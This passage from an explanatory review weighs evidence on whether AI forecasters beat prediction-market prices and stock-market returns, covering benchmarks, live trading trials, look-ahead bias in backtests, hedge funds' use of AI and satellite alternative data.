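| 76 from ForecastBench's platforms | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 | 87% |
| 64 from markets still open in August 2025 | 0.100 | 0.111 | – | – |

The first row is the most informative. The system was less accurate than the market price, but combining the two gave a more accurate forecast than the price alone. The 95% confidence interval for the system's weight in that combination is 12% to 47%. If the combined forecast is close to the best available, the difference in score implies that the price typically differed from it by about 7 cents. Kalshi charges at most 1.75 cents a contract, so an improvement of this size might have been worth trading on, though the test ignored fees and the gap between buying and selling prices.

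There are several reasons to be cautious about this result. The 1,610 questions come from only 322 markets, each sampled on five dates, so they provide less evidence than 1,610 independent questions would. Alur and colleagues call these markets liquid, but they required only 5,000 contracts traded over a market's whole life, which could be less than $5,000. Some of the gain may therefore come from markets where little money was at stake. They also ran the system after the events had happened, and estimated that 1.65% of its search results contained information from after the forecast date. Removing the suspect results from a ForecastBench test barely changed the score on that test. The test on open markets avoids this problem, and the AI beat the market price there, but 64 questions are too few to tell whether it was really better.

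The system needed search to get these results. Without it, the system scored 0.361 on the same 64 questions, worse than answering 50% every time. Other studies have also found that models forecast poorly from memory. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), the average of several models' forecasts on Manifold questions had about twice the Brier score of Manifold's price from August 2025, when the most recent model's training data ended.

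*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models, again without search, on questions from a set of 3,000 that Polymarket had already settled. On events after the models' training, the four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, better than the score of about 0.216 from always giving the overall frequency of "yes". Newer versions were no better, and Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly worse than Opus 4.1. The paper did not compare the models with Polymarket's prices, so it shows that the models had useful information about the questions but not whether traders already had it.

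### Old information that the price had missed

Even models without search can add accuracy to a market price. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) tested four fairly small models, the largest with about 120 billion parameters, on 4,974 questions. Each model's training data ended at least 31 days before the forecast date, and none saw the price. The best single model had a Brier score 25% higher (worse) than the existing forecast, which was usually a market price or a crowd's estimate. Combining all four models with that forecast improved on it by 3.35% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 4.9%).

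Tiwari and colleagues set the weights using only questions that had already resolved. They also adjusted the existing forecasts for past calibration errors before making the comparison, so most of the gain should not come from correcting something like the favourite-longshot bias.

This result bears directly on whether recombining existing information can beat a market. The models had read nothing from the previous month, so traders could in principle have had all the same information. If the gain is real, the existing forecasts did not fully reflect old public information, as one would expect if such information takes effort to process.

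The gain was very uneven, though. The last column of the table shows the typical gap between the existing forecast and the combined one, assuming the combined one was about as good as possible.

| Source of the existing forecast | Its Brier score | Combined with the models | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, real money | 0.0601 | 0.0597 | 2 points |
| Manifold, play money | 0.0731 | 0.0694 | 6 points |
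| INFER, a forecasting crowd | 0.0716 | 0.0668 | 7 points |

On Polymarket, the improvement was too small to distinguish from zero. Within platforms, too, the models improved more on less active questions. In a separate check on later questions, they improved the Brier score by 0.0020 on the least active quarter, measured by the number of traders or forecasters or the amount of trading, and by 0.00015 on the most active quarter. Active questions may differ from quiet ones in other ways, but the pattern remained when Tiwari and colleagues adjusted for the platform, the time left and how close the price was to 0 or 100.

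Tiwari and colleagues made the forecasts retrospectively and could not rule out that a model's training data included an outcome. On a further 1,173 questions from 2026, the gain was about the same size, but its confidence interval included zero. The models were much weaker than the best systems available and could not use search. A stronger system might find more that the price did not reflect, or it might mostly find what traders using the same tools had already found.

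### Copying the price

Tiwari and colleagues also tried showing the models the existing forecast. This reduced how much the models could improve its Brier score, from 0.0015 to 0.0007. A model that sees a price tends to move towards it, and so loses some of the independent judgement that made its forecast useful.

ForecastBench's main leaderboard has this problem, because it gives entrants the platform's price along with the question. In the pseudonymous forum post *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined how much the entrants added to that price. ForecastBench's organizers ran models both with and without it. The models' median score on the benchmark's index, where higher is better and always answering 50% scores 50, was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so on average the models' changes to the price made it worse.

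Dominus then tested 527 entries, each with at least 50 resolved platform questions, up to 11 August 2026. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price. None was reliably more accurate once Dominus allowed for the number of tests.

ForecastBench's scoring rule uses the market price on the day the forecasts were due, ten days after the price in the prompt, so the post is not quite right to describe this as a comparison with the price that entrants were shown. The later price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084. It is the right one for judging whether an AI can beat the market, since it comes from the same moment as the forecast. The earlier price is fairer for judging whether an AI improved on what it was given. By that measure the result is a little milder, with 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries (75%) doing no better than copying the price.

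Cassi and the median superforecaster came close to beating the later price by a statistically significant margin. Cassi's squared error was on average 0.022 lower than the price's (p = 0.004), and the median superforecaster's was 0.017 lower (p = 0.017). Both differences would normally count as significant, but among 527 forecasters with no advantage over the price, about two would have p-values as low as 0.004 by chance. Dominus used a standard correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%. Under that correction, if only one of the 527 forecasters stood out, its p-value would have to be below about 0.0001.

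Dominus argues that it is still fair to consider these two results without the correction, because other people had singled out both forecasters beforehand. This is a good argument for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human reference from the start. It is weaker for Cassi, which the Forecasting Research Institute had singled out because it topped the same leaderboard, on largely the same questions. Any good luck Cassi had would therefore have helped it get chosen. Its result is promising but needs confirming on new questions.

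It is hard to tell from the forecasts alone which systems are copying market prices. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen. One anonymous entry in the leaderboard's top 30 was within half a percentage point of the price on 67% of its forecasts. But about half of the platform questions had a price within five points of 0 or 100, where any sensible forecast would be close to the price. The superforecasters had seen prices too, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed "about right".

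An AI that isn't given the market price can still find it. In July 2026, the *Financial Times* tested an AI system on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024. According to Good Judgment's summary, the AI did as well as the market but no better, and explained that for one forecast it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". An AI that relies heavily on market prices will match the market without showing any ability to improve on it.

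Good Judgment also says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on Federal Reserve rate decisions. In September 2025, they were certain of a rate cut, while market prices implied a probability in the low 90s, and the Fed did cut rates. But if the right probability had been 92%, a forecast of 100% would still have looked better 92% of the time. The Fed makes only eight scheduled decisions a year, so the *Financial Times* test covered little more than a dozen, too few to show a small advantage.

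### When the AI has to trade

Prophet Arena, a benchmark that uses events from Kalshi, measures both accuracy and profit. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models the same news articles and current prices for 1,367 events that ended before 11 October 2025. GPT-5, the most accurate of the five models they highlight, had a Brier score of 0.184 and the market had 0.187, a difference too small to show which was more accurate. Several models were more accurate than the price when an event was still far off, but traders reacted faster to late news, and the price was more accurate in the last hours.

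Yang and colleagues then calculated how much a trader would have got back by staking $1 on every contract, on whichever side was better value according to a model's forecast. The trader would have got back 94 cents per dollar using GPT-5's forecasts, and less than 90 cents using those of most models.

This is a harsh test of profit, because the trader has to bet even when the model's forecast is close to the price, and so pays to trade on meaningless differences. Another difficulty is that the Brier score weights events equally, while the return weights contracts equally. The average event had more than 50 contracts, and one with a hundred unlikely outcomes counts once in the Brier score and a hundred times in the return. A trader who bet only on large disagreements might have done better, but the result shows how easily someone can lose money using a forecast as accurate as the market's.

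In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, $10,000 each in real money to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. The models chose their own bets and could search the web, keep notes and trade every 15 to 45 minutes. All six lost between 16% and 31% of their starting capital.

From 9 February, the same models also traded on Polymarket, where they lost only 1.1% on average. The Kalshi test limited them to 29 series of contracts, on subjects such as temperatures, cryptocurrencies and stock indices, while on Polymarket they could look for opportunities in any market. This freedom may have helped by letting them avoid markets where they had no advantage. The Polymarket test also lasted half as long and used different trading tools, which could also explain the smaller loss.

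Doing more research didn't help the models, since the number of searches they ran had no correlation with their returns. One model won 71% of its settled bets on Polymarket, but we can't tell how profitable those bets were without knowing the prices it paid. In a later three-day trial with simulated money, Gemini 3.1 Pro made 6% on Polymarket, but three days is too short to show much about skill.

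Four newer AI systems also failed to beat the betting odds at the 2026 football World Cup. Before each of the 104 matches, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok searched for information, gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and placed a virtual bet. None had a better Brier score than the odds. Their returns ranged from a loss of 18% to a gain of 10%, and betting the same amount on the favourite in every match would have returned more than any of them did. All four lost money when they bet against the market.

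The four systems chose the same most likely result in 92% of matches. Much of the difference in their returns must therefore have come from how they bet, not from different views about who would win. Forecasters this similar would soon compete away each other's profits.

A football World Cup is among the most heavily covered public events, and bookmakers can lose a lot of money by setting poor odds. Most of Prophet Arena's events were also sports. An AI with only public information should find it easier to make money on questions that few people have studied.

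### Thin markets

The 2024 US elections allow a comparison between large and small markets on the same exchange. Poll-based forecasts from newspapers and websites are a form of recombination, since they turn polls and other public data into probabilities. In *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, Crane and Strumpf calculated what a trader would have made by following such forecasts on Kalshi. Each day, the hypothetical trader bought one contract in each race, on whichever side was priced below its forecast probability. The table gives the results for FiveThirtyEight's forecasts, before fees.

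| Contests | Amount traded on Kalshi | Profit or loss per dollar staked |
|---|---|---|
| National presidential race | $168 million | −92 cents |
| Presidential race in each state | $48 million | −8 cents |
| 19 Senate races | $10 million | +5 cents |
| Control of the House of Representatives | $424,000 | +32 cents |
| 24 House districts | $236,000 | +58 cents |

None of the three poll-based forecasts in the study would have made money on the presidency. Of the three, only FiveThirtyEight forecast the House districts, where its Brier score was 0.192 against Kalshi's 0.241.

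The results for the presidency depend heavily on one event. The poll-based forecasts gave Donald Trump a lower chance than Kalshi did, and Trump won. If Kamala Harris had won, the same strategy would have made a large profit. The House result is not much more reliable, because Kalshi opened those contracts only six days before the election and a national swing would have affected many of the districts together. The study acknowledges that it can't separate the effect of a thin market from that of a bad week.

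Still, thin trading may well be the reason. FiveThirtyEight published its House forecasts for free, so following them took no AI and almost no processing. Someone who had bought a tenth of everything traded in the 24 districts would have staked about $24,000 and made about $14,000, or less if the purchases had raised prices. That profit would not attract a trading firm, but it might be worthwhile for someone with a cheap AI.

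In the study, Kalshi users who made a single trade had the lowest returns of any group, and most of their money was on Harris. Those who made more than 5,000 trades had the highest returns and accounted for 79% of the volume. SportsGameOdds' *Prediction Markets Beat Professional Forecasters* summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* analysis of 1.6 million prediction market accounts, in which 0.1% of the accounts made 67% of the profits, nearly $500 million. More than 1.1 million accounts were unprofitable. Kalshi has said it has 2.9 losing users for every winning one.

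The typical user had lost less than $100, but the worst tenth had lost an average of $4,000 each. If that means a tenth of the 1.6 million accounts, they lost about $640 million in total, enough to cover most of the roughly $750 million that the winners made. A forecaster's profits would then come less from the many casual users than from a smaller group who keep losing heavily. Some kinds of contract are especially bad for buyers. On more than 35,000 Kalshi markets about whether a public figure would say a particular word, people who bet on "yes" lost an average of 11% of their stake.

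The founder of Preseen, an AI forecasting company, told Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, that the company's AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. The money would have had to grow almost fivefold each month on average. Alexander believed the claim but gave no trading records to support it.

If the gain from $35 to $2 million is real, it could in theory have been luck. Someone who makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of making that gain, however they size the bets. If 1.6 million people tried, as many as 28 might succeed. But very few people bet so boldly, and fees make the odds worse, so skill seems the better explanation. Preseen's AI also came third in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament for people and bots, and first in another on financial questions, although it was only about 40th partway through the summer tournament.

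Alexander thinks the advantage came from speed and patience as much as from accuracy. A skilled person might need hours to find a mispriced market and work out the right probability, and could bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrected. An AI can do this in hundreds of markets a week. This would explain how an AI could make a fortune on Kalshi without being much more accurate than the price on any large market.

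It would also explain why the profits ran out. When Alexander asked whether the AI could do the same again, the founder said no, because the AI had already taken the limited easy money on Kalshi and other people with similar AIs were starting to compete for what was left.

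## AI stock selection from public data

The US stock market has far more money in it than Kalshi, but AI forecasters there compete with investors who spend heavily on research. Researchers have tested AI stock picking on decades of old data and on new data as it arrived, and the two kinds of test produced very different results.

### An AI analyst for 3,300 funds

The largest gain comes from *The Shadow Price of "Public" Information* (2025), in which Ed deHaan, Chanseok Lee, Miao Liu and Suzie Noh gave US mutual funds a hypothetical extra analyst, a random forest model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts shares with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company is above a certain size. According to CXO Advisory's *"Hire" an AI Analyst?* (2025), the researchers retrained the model every year on a growing set of past data starting in 1980. It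 used 170 variables, from interest rates and credit ratings to the tone of earnings calls, all from public sources easily available to fund managers.

Every quarter from 1990 to 2020, the AI in *An AI Analyst Made 30 Years of Stock Picks* (Walsh, 2025) started with the real holdings of about 3,300 actively managed funds. It sorted shares into ten groups by how well it expected them to do, then swapped holdings with poor prospects for similar shares with better ones. It sold holdings that looked particularly bad and put the money in an index fund. It had to keep each fund's risk and number of holdings about the same, but still changed roughly half of the average portfolio. At the end of each quarter, the researchers recorded the gain and reset the fund to its real holdings.

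The average fund earned $2.8 million of alpha a quarter and charged $3.6 million in fees. The AI's changes would have added $17.1 million, and the AI outperformed 93% of managers. DeHaan and colleagues found this result so surprising that they spent a year looking for a mistake. The AI did just as well when it could choose its own portfolio with few constraints.

DeHaan and colleagues interpret the $17.1 million as a lower bound on what it would have cost managers to process more public information. In standard theory, a manager keeps paying for analysis until another dollar of it brings in only one more dollar. If managers left $17.1 million a quarter unclaimed, getting it would have cost them at least that much. The cost could be higher, because a cost of $30 million would have deterred them too.

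This reasoning assumes that managers knew about the gain. Some probably didn't, since Cohen and colleagues found that investors had missed changes in company reports that they could have found with Microsoft Word. It also assumes that a manager benefits from the gain as much as the fund's clients do. A manager who collects $3.6 million in fees would not spend $5 million on analysis that earned clients $17.1 million, unless the better results attracted enough new money to pay for the analysis. The $17.1 million is therefore better evidence that prices left out a lot of public information than it is of the cost of using that information.

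The AI also had advantages over managers. It used a random forest, a method statisticians developed between 1995 and 2001. Walsh writes that an investment firm could have done the same work by hiring enough quantitative analysts, but in 1990 those analysts would have had to invent the method first. The researchers also chose their 170 variables after three decades of further research into what predicts share prices, which may have helped the AI even though it trained only on past data.

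The AI in DeHaan and colleagues' study mostly used simple variables, such as a company's size and the value of its shares traded, and combined them in complicated ways. The researchers had expected it to depend on more sophisticated ones, such as the tone of earnings calls. Every professional investor already had the simple numbers, so the result supports the view that recombining public information can be profitable by itself. But size and trading volume also indicate how hard a share is to sell, so part of the gain may be a reward for holding shares that other investors avoid.

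The simulation also changes one fund at a time, as if no other fund had the AI. Noh told Walsh that if every investor used it, "much of the advantage would go away", as the models of wide adoption predict. A rough calculation shows that the gains can't be added up across funds. If 1,000 funds had each gained $17.1 million a quarter, together they would have made $68 billion a year. Kadan and Manela's estimate of $3.5 million per stock implies that all informed traders together make only about $14 billion a year on 4,000 US stocks.

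### Look-ahead bias

DeHaan and colleagues could choose which years of data to train their random forest on. This is much harder with a language model, because developers train it on news and commentary from many years at once. When it is tested on share prices from 2020, it may draw on training data that shows what happened. The test would then have look-ahead bias, meaning that the forecaster used information nobody had at the time.

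Kodak is an extreme example. On 28 July 2020, it announced a $765 million government loan to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs, and the next day its shares rose by as much as 318%. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) gave Meta's Llama 3.3 only the company's name, its ticker symbol and the date, and asked whether the price had gone up or down, with "don't know" as a third option. The model gave "up" a probability of 99.99%.

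Gao and colleagues asked the same question about many other companies and dates. They used the combined probability of "up" and "down" to measure how much the model seemed to remember. That probability was clearly above zero for the years in the model's training data, which ended in December 2023, and fell almost to zero right after that.

The model then rated old headlines as good, neutral or bad news for the company. Each step up in the rating was associated with a 0.21% higher return the next day. This link was about a third stronger when the memory measure was one standard deviation higher. For headlines from 2024, memory made no significant difference. Some of the model's apparent skill with old headlines therefore came from memory.

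A model may have memorized how share prices moved without using that information in its forecasts. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved during 2022, without giving it any data. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always giving the more common answer. But when Wang gave it market data and asked for forecasts, including the real company names didn't make the forecasts more accurate. Researchers therefore need to check each task for bias from memorized outcomes.

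Look-ahead bias can also come from the test data. Wang tested a simple rule of buying shares after good earnings news and selling them short after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% a trade when Wang matched headlines to prices by date, but lost 0.07% when Wang matched them by the minute and traded at the next opening. The difference came from 178 headlines that appeared after the market closed, which the first version traded on at that day's closing price.

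The choice of companies can also leak information about the future into a test. Wang's test used 56 companies that are large in 2026, which an investor in 2020 couldn't have identified. Holding equal amounts of all 56 would have returned 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large US companies.

Hiding names and dates helps, but Gao and colleagues note that it doesn't remove all traces of memory. Testing only on events after the model's training avoids the problem, provided the researchers know when the training ended. FutureSearch asked three models whose developers hadn't published that date; two were off by months and the third never answered. An AI that searches the web can also look up what happened. To prevent this, FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs* describes saving 10,000 to 20,000 web pages per question in advance and letting the AI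 search only those.

### Trading on headlines

*Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?* (Lopez-Lira and Tang, 2023) tested models on headlines about 4,123 US companies from October 2021 to May 2024, a period after the models' training data ended. GPT-4 classified each headline as good, bad or neutral for the share price. It was right about the direction of the market's first reaction on about 90% of days, but traders could not have profited from this because the price moved before they could act.

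The possible profit came from prices that kept moving the same way for another day or two. Buying shares with good overnight news and shorting those with bad news earned 0.34% a day before trading costs. The effect was strongest for small companies and for bad news. Prices reflected earnings reports and clinical trial results quickly, but took longer to reflect share dealing by company insiders and presentations at specialist conferences. This fits the idea that information stays out of prices when it is hard to process. But Lopez-Lira and Tang think only traders with very low costs, such as market makers, could have profited from it.

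The strategy became less profitable over time. Lopez-Lira and Tang suggest that this was partly because more investors began using language models. The table adds the dates when ChatGPT and GPT-4 became available to the public, and an approximate standard error for each Sharpe ratio, based only on the length of the period.

| Period | Sharpe ratio | Approximate standard error | What the public could use |
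|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2021 | 6.54 | 2.0 | Neither |
| 2022 | 3.68 | 1.0 | ChatGPT from 30 November |
| 2023 | 2.33 | 1.0 | GPT-4 from 14 March |
| January–May 2024 | 1.22 | 1.5 | Both |

The overall fall is probably real, since the first and last figures differ by about two standard errors. But more than half of it happened between late 2021 and 2022, and ChatGPT was available only for the last month of that period. Its adoption can't explain that part of the fall, although some professionals were already using earlier language models. Chance or a change in the market could explain it. The later decline fits ChatGPT's adoption better, but is too small to distinguish from chance. Lopez-Lira and Tang call the evidence suggestive.

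In Wang's data for 2026, the stocks of the ten large companies with the most earnings news moved 0.40% in the direction of that news within about an hour, relative to the S&P 500 fund. A trader who bought or sold at that point and held until the next day's close would have gained another 0.41% on average after costs. With only 143 events, this gain could easily be due to chance, but a slower trader might still be able to profit.

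### Two tests with live research

In *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (2026), Chen and Pu avoided look-ahead bias by collecting forecasts in real time. From April 2025, they asked a leading US language model every night about each company in the Russell 1000, an index of roughly the 1,000 largest US companies. The model searched the web, chose what to read, and rated each stock from −5 to +5. By January 2026, Chen and Pu had almost 156,000 ratings.

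Chen and Pu then calculated the return from buying the 20 highest-rated shares at the market open and updating the portfolio each morning with the new ratings. Over nine months this portfolio gained about 50%, compared with 26% for the index. After adjusting for six common sources of return, such as exposure to the market and to growth companies, they report an alpha of 0.184% a day (t-statistic 2.46), or about 46% a year. The portfolio replaced 57% of its shares each day, but they were so cheap to trade that costs would have taken less than a tenth of the alpha.

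The draft is inconsistent about these figures. Its regression tables give an alpha of 33.4 basis points and a Sharpe ratio of 3.23, but its text gives a Sharpe ratio of 2.43. The lower figures are more plausible, because the average daily return in the tables would have compounded to more than 70% over the 158 trading days they cover, not 50%.

The AI may have had some ability to pick losers that the test was too short to detect. The alpha of the lowest-rated shares was not significantly different from zero, but Chen and Pu's estimates were mostly between −10 and −20 basis points a day, about as far from zero as the figure for the highest-rated shares, though less certain. Chen and Pu suggest that bad news is harder to read, since companies play it down and people on social media urge each other to buy after a fall. Lopez-Lira and Tang, however, found GPT-4's ratings especially useful after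 bad news, though their sample included many smaller companies.

The alpha of the highest-rated shares may also partly reflect a preference for companies that profit from AI, rather than skill. The AI gave its best average ratings to Broadcom, Nvidia and Microsoft. Chen and Pu adjusted for a general preference for growth companies, but not for this one. If companies that profit from AI did unusually well for nine months, an AI that always rated them highly would appear skilled at picking stocks.

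On 5 August 2025, FutureSearch's AI agents forecast the long-term revenue, profit margins and payouts to shareholders of every company in the S&P 500. According to FutureSearch's *Can AI Forecast Stocks Through Fundamental Analysis?*, this cost at least $10,000 and would have taken human experts at least 1,000 hours. FutureSearch then built a hypothetical portfolio, buying the stocks that looked most undervalued and shorting those that looked most overvalued, with equal amounts on both sides and no overall bet on any industry.

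By May 2026, the portfolio had gained 26.6%, compared with 16.9% for the S&P 500. FutureSearch reports a Sharpe ratio of 3.1 and an annualized alpha of 21%. If that alpha is right, a good part of the gain came from something other than stock selection, such as interest or general market movements, because 26.6% in nine months is roughly 35% a year. FutureSearch has stopped actively updating the tool, and its published results end in May 2026.

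FutureSearch tentatively concludes that accuracy came mostly from research, and less from judgement about what the research meant. All this research combined information that was already public. If the conclusion is right, the main benefit of AI is that it makes public facts easier to find and extract. But FutureSearch argues this on the grounds that most of the text its models processed went into researching the present rather than reasoning about the future, which shows where the effort went but not what made the forecasts accurate. A better test would compare these forecasts with ones the same models made after less research.

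### What nine months can show

A strategy's t-statistic is roughly its annual Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years. FutureSearch's Sharpe ratio of 3.1 over nine months gives a t-statistic of about 2.7. A strategy with no skill would do that well about 0.4% of the time. This is strong evidence of skill if FutureSearch's portfolio was the only one of its kind. But if 100 firms without any skill had each started a similar portfolio, there would be about a 30% chance that at least one did as well, and that firm would be the most likely to publish its results.

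Even if both AIs have real skill, nine months is too short to measure it precisely. A 95% confidence interval for FutureSearch's Sharpe ratio runs from about 0.8 to 5.4. For Chen and Pu's alpha, it runs from about 4 to 33 basis points a day, or 9% to 83% a year.

A short test can also miss a good strategy. The table shows a strategy's chance of getting a statistically significant positive result in a nine-month test, and how long the test would have to run for that chance to be 80%.

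| True annual Sharpe ratio | Chance of a significant result in nine months | Years needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 31 |
| 1 | 14% | 8 |
| 2 | 41% | 2 |
| 3 | 74% | 0.9 |

A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 would need luck to reach statistical significance in nine months, because its measured ratio would have to be at least 2.3. Strategies like it that reached significance would have an average measured ratio of about 2.8. The two nine-month tests reported ratios of 2.43 and 3.1. If people mostly hear about significant results, we would expect figures like these from AIs whose real advantage is much smaller than it looks.

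### Many runs of the same test

Wang reduced the role of luck by running the same test many times. Six language models from four companies made 91 runs through three periods: the 2020 crash and recovery, the falling market of 2022, and the rising market of 2026 up to 11 November. After every fifth trading day, the model received price indicators and up to three recent headlines for each of 56 large companies. It started with $100,000 and could hold shares in up to ten of these companies.

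None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. But a single run was a weak test, because a year's alpha had a standard error of about 7.2 percentage points, so only an alpha above roughly 14% would have counted as significant. The average alpha, which is more informative, was −2.3% a year, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. For these models under these conditions, that interval rules out gains close to those in the two nine-month tests.

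In the typical run, exposure to the market (which investors call "beta", as in Wang's title) and to particular styles of share accounted for 78% of the return. Wang also compared each trade with the same trade in a random share from the same sector on the same day. The models' decisions ranked at the 54th percentile on average, compared with the 50th expected without skill.

The models also timed the 2020 crash badly. On average, they had 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak, 14% at the bottom and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery. A simple rule that followed price trends earned more than any model in both 2020 and 2026.

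Ranking the models on a single run of each would have been mostly unreliable. Two runs of the same model that differed only in a random starting number ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models' average returns in 2026 were only 8.7 points apart.

FinSABER, an earlier benchmark that Wang cites, tested language-model strategies over two decades and more than 100 stocks. Other researchers had reported advantages over shorter periods and with fewer companies, but these became much smaller in the broader test. The poor results are more convincing because the models' training data probably covered many of those years, so look-ahead bias should have helped them.

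The models in Wang's test may have done worse than Chen and Pu's because most were small or mid-sized and none could search the web or read company filings. The few headlines they received didn't seem to help. Wang removed the headlines for two of the models and, in a separate test, paired each company with another company's headlines. Neither change made returns measurably worse.

Price indicators may be a particularly poor input for a language model. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, gave GPT-4o the past 12 weeks of returns for groups of ten unnamed shares and asked it to rank how they would do the following week. It predicted that recent winners would keep winning, but share returns tend to reverse over such short periods, so its rankings were slightly worse than random. Having it first study research on this mistake reduced the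 error by only about 30%. Claude and Gemini models behaved similarly when forecasting the whole market, so investors who use different models could still make the same mistake.

The negative results are therefore strongest for general-purpose models given prices and a few headlines about large companies. They don't rule out an advantage for an AI that does extensive research on each company, but the only evidence for that advantage so far is two short tests.

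### Funds with real money

Some investment funds already use AI to trade, so researchers can check whether they do better than funds that don't. Because funds don't usually reveal which tools they use, Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Asset Management*, inferred it from the funds' trades. They had ChatGPT analyze companies' calls with investors, then measured how much of each hedge fund's trading this analysis could explain beyond what ordinary financial figures did. By this measure, 21% of hedge funds had started using generative AI in 2022, more than 40% in 2023, and nearly 60% in 2024.

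After ChatGPT's release, hedge funds at the 75th percentile of AI reliance earned 1.8 to 3.5 percentage points more alpha a year than those at the 25th percentile. This gain is far smaller than the gains in simulations, but real funds earned it while competing with each other.

It is less clear that AI caused it. A fund whose analysts listened carefully to company calls might make the same trades as ChatGPT without using it. Sheng and colleagues estimate from the years before 2022 that this produces false positives for only about 2% of funds, and a survey of fund managers supports their measure. But the 21% for 2022 seems high, given that ChatGPT came out on 30 November that year. Programmers could use a closely related model from March, which may explain part of that figure.

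Mutual fund returns provide a check on deHaan and colleagues' simulation. *Active Machine-Learning-Based Trading and Mutual Fund Performance* measures how closely funds' trades matched the signals of a neural network that used both figures and text. The tenth of funds that matched the signals most closely beat the tenth that matched them least by 2.4% to 3.0% a year after adjusting for risk. If the average fund in deHaan and colleagues' study charged 1% of its assets a year, the simulated gain of $17.1 million a quarter would be nearly 5% a year. The difference among actual funds is smaller, and some of it came from lower expenses and trading costs, which a fund could achieve without AI.

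Sheng and colleagues found no significant gain from generative AI at small or young hedge funds, or at investment companies other than hedge funds. These firms could all use ChatGPT, so access to it can't have been enough to raise returns. The gains were larger at hedge funds that employed AI specialists. Large funds can also afford data that isn't public, so their higher returns don't show how much they earned from public information alone.

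## What newly gathered information earns, and whether AI can gather it

A program can still profit when prices already reflect most of what it can read, by finding out something nobody has published. Investors buy such information as alternative data, which comes from outside company reports and official statistics. Examples are satellite images, card payments and mobile phone location records. *Does Alternative Data Improve Financial Forecasting?* (Dessaint, Foucault and Frésard, 2021) cites a count of more than 400 providers in 2020, when investment firms spent nearly $2 billion on such data.

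### Counting cars from space

Sam Walton, the founder of Walmart, used to fly over car parks and count the cars to see how his stores were doing. In early 2011, RS Metrics began selling investors similar counts from satellite images. Software counted the cars and people checked the results.

In *On the Capital Market Consequences of Big Data* (2025), Katona, Painter and colleagues used 4.7 million of these daily counts, from 67,078 stores belonging to 44 US retailers, to find out what the data were worth. For each retailer and quarter, they calculated the share of parking spaces that were full and compared it with the share at the same stores a year earlier. At Target, for example, the share fell from 26.94% in the third quarter of 2015 to 26.37% a year later, a relative drop of about 2%.

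They then calculated the return over the three days around each earnings report from buying the quarter of retailers whose car parks had filled up most and shorting the quarter whose car parks had emptied most. The first group beat similar shares by 1.66% and the second lagged them by 3.10%, a gap of 4.76% (95% confidence interval 2.4% to 7.1%). Borrowing the shares to short cost almost nothing.

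That is a very large return for three days. Comparing the wording of company reports, which needs only public documents, earned at most about 7% in a year. An investor who made the car-park trade every quarter would have earned about 19% a year on the amount staked on each side, before trading costs, and the money would have been free for other uses most of the time. But the car counts covered only 44 companies, while the word comparison worked across thousands.

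The counts also cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, and buyers had to pay their own staff to analyse them. A fund would have had to stake about $1.6 million on each side every quarter to earn back a $300,000 subscription. An individual who staked $50,000 on each side would have made about $9,500 a year, too little to pay for the data.

The main buyers were a small number of hedge funds. Many mutual funds could easily have staked $1.6 million, so the price alone can't explain why most of them didn't subscribe. Fund managers and analysts also said that such data were hard to value and to combine with their existing work. In 2011, nobody could have known that trading on the counts would earn 4.76% a quarter.

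Short sales rose sharply in the five trading days before bad earnings reports, while individual investors were buying the same shares. After the satellite counts went on sale, the effective gap between buying and selling prices before earnings reports widened for covered retailers by 19% of its average, compared with similar retailers that the satellites did not cover. The Glosten–Milgrom model predicts this widening. The evidence about individual investors is less certain, because the method for identifying their trades misses many.

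People who simply hold the shares may get some of this money back. *Is Information Risk Priced?* uses cloud cover over car parks to measure the risk of trading against investors with satellite images, and finds that shares in retailers with more of this risk later earn higher returns.

### How long the advantage lasted

If enough investors trade on car counts, the share price should move before the earnings report, leaving less to gain from the report itself. Katona and colleagues found no detectable change, on average, in how early the price moved. When they looked at each year separately, the price moved clearly earlier only about three years after a retailer's counts went on sale. Eight years after RS Metrics started selling the counts, Quartz reported that investors could still make money from them, but expected new sellers to drive down the price of the data and end the advantage.

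*Big Data as a Governance Mechanism* (Zhu, 2019) found that share prices became more informative when satellite images and records of online purchases became available. Zhu compared companies that sell to consumers, which these data cover well, with related companies that don't sell to consumers. Executives also made less money trading their own companies' shares, presumably because prices already reflected more of what they knew. Zhu studied two types of data, which may be why she found a clearer effect than Katona and colleagues did. She told Knowledge at Wharton that at least 20% of hedge funds with more than $1 billion had several people looking for new data sets.

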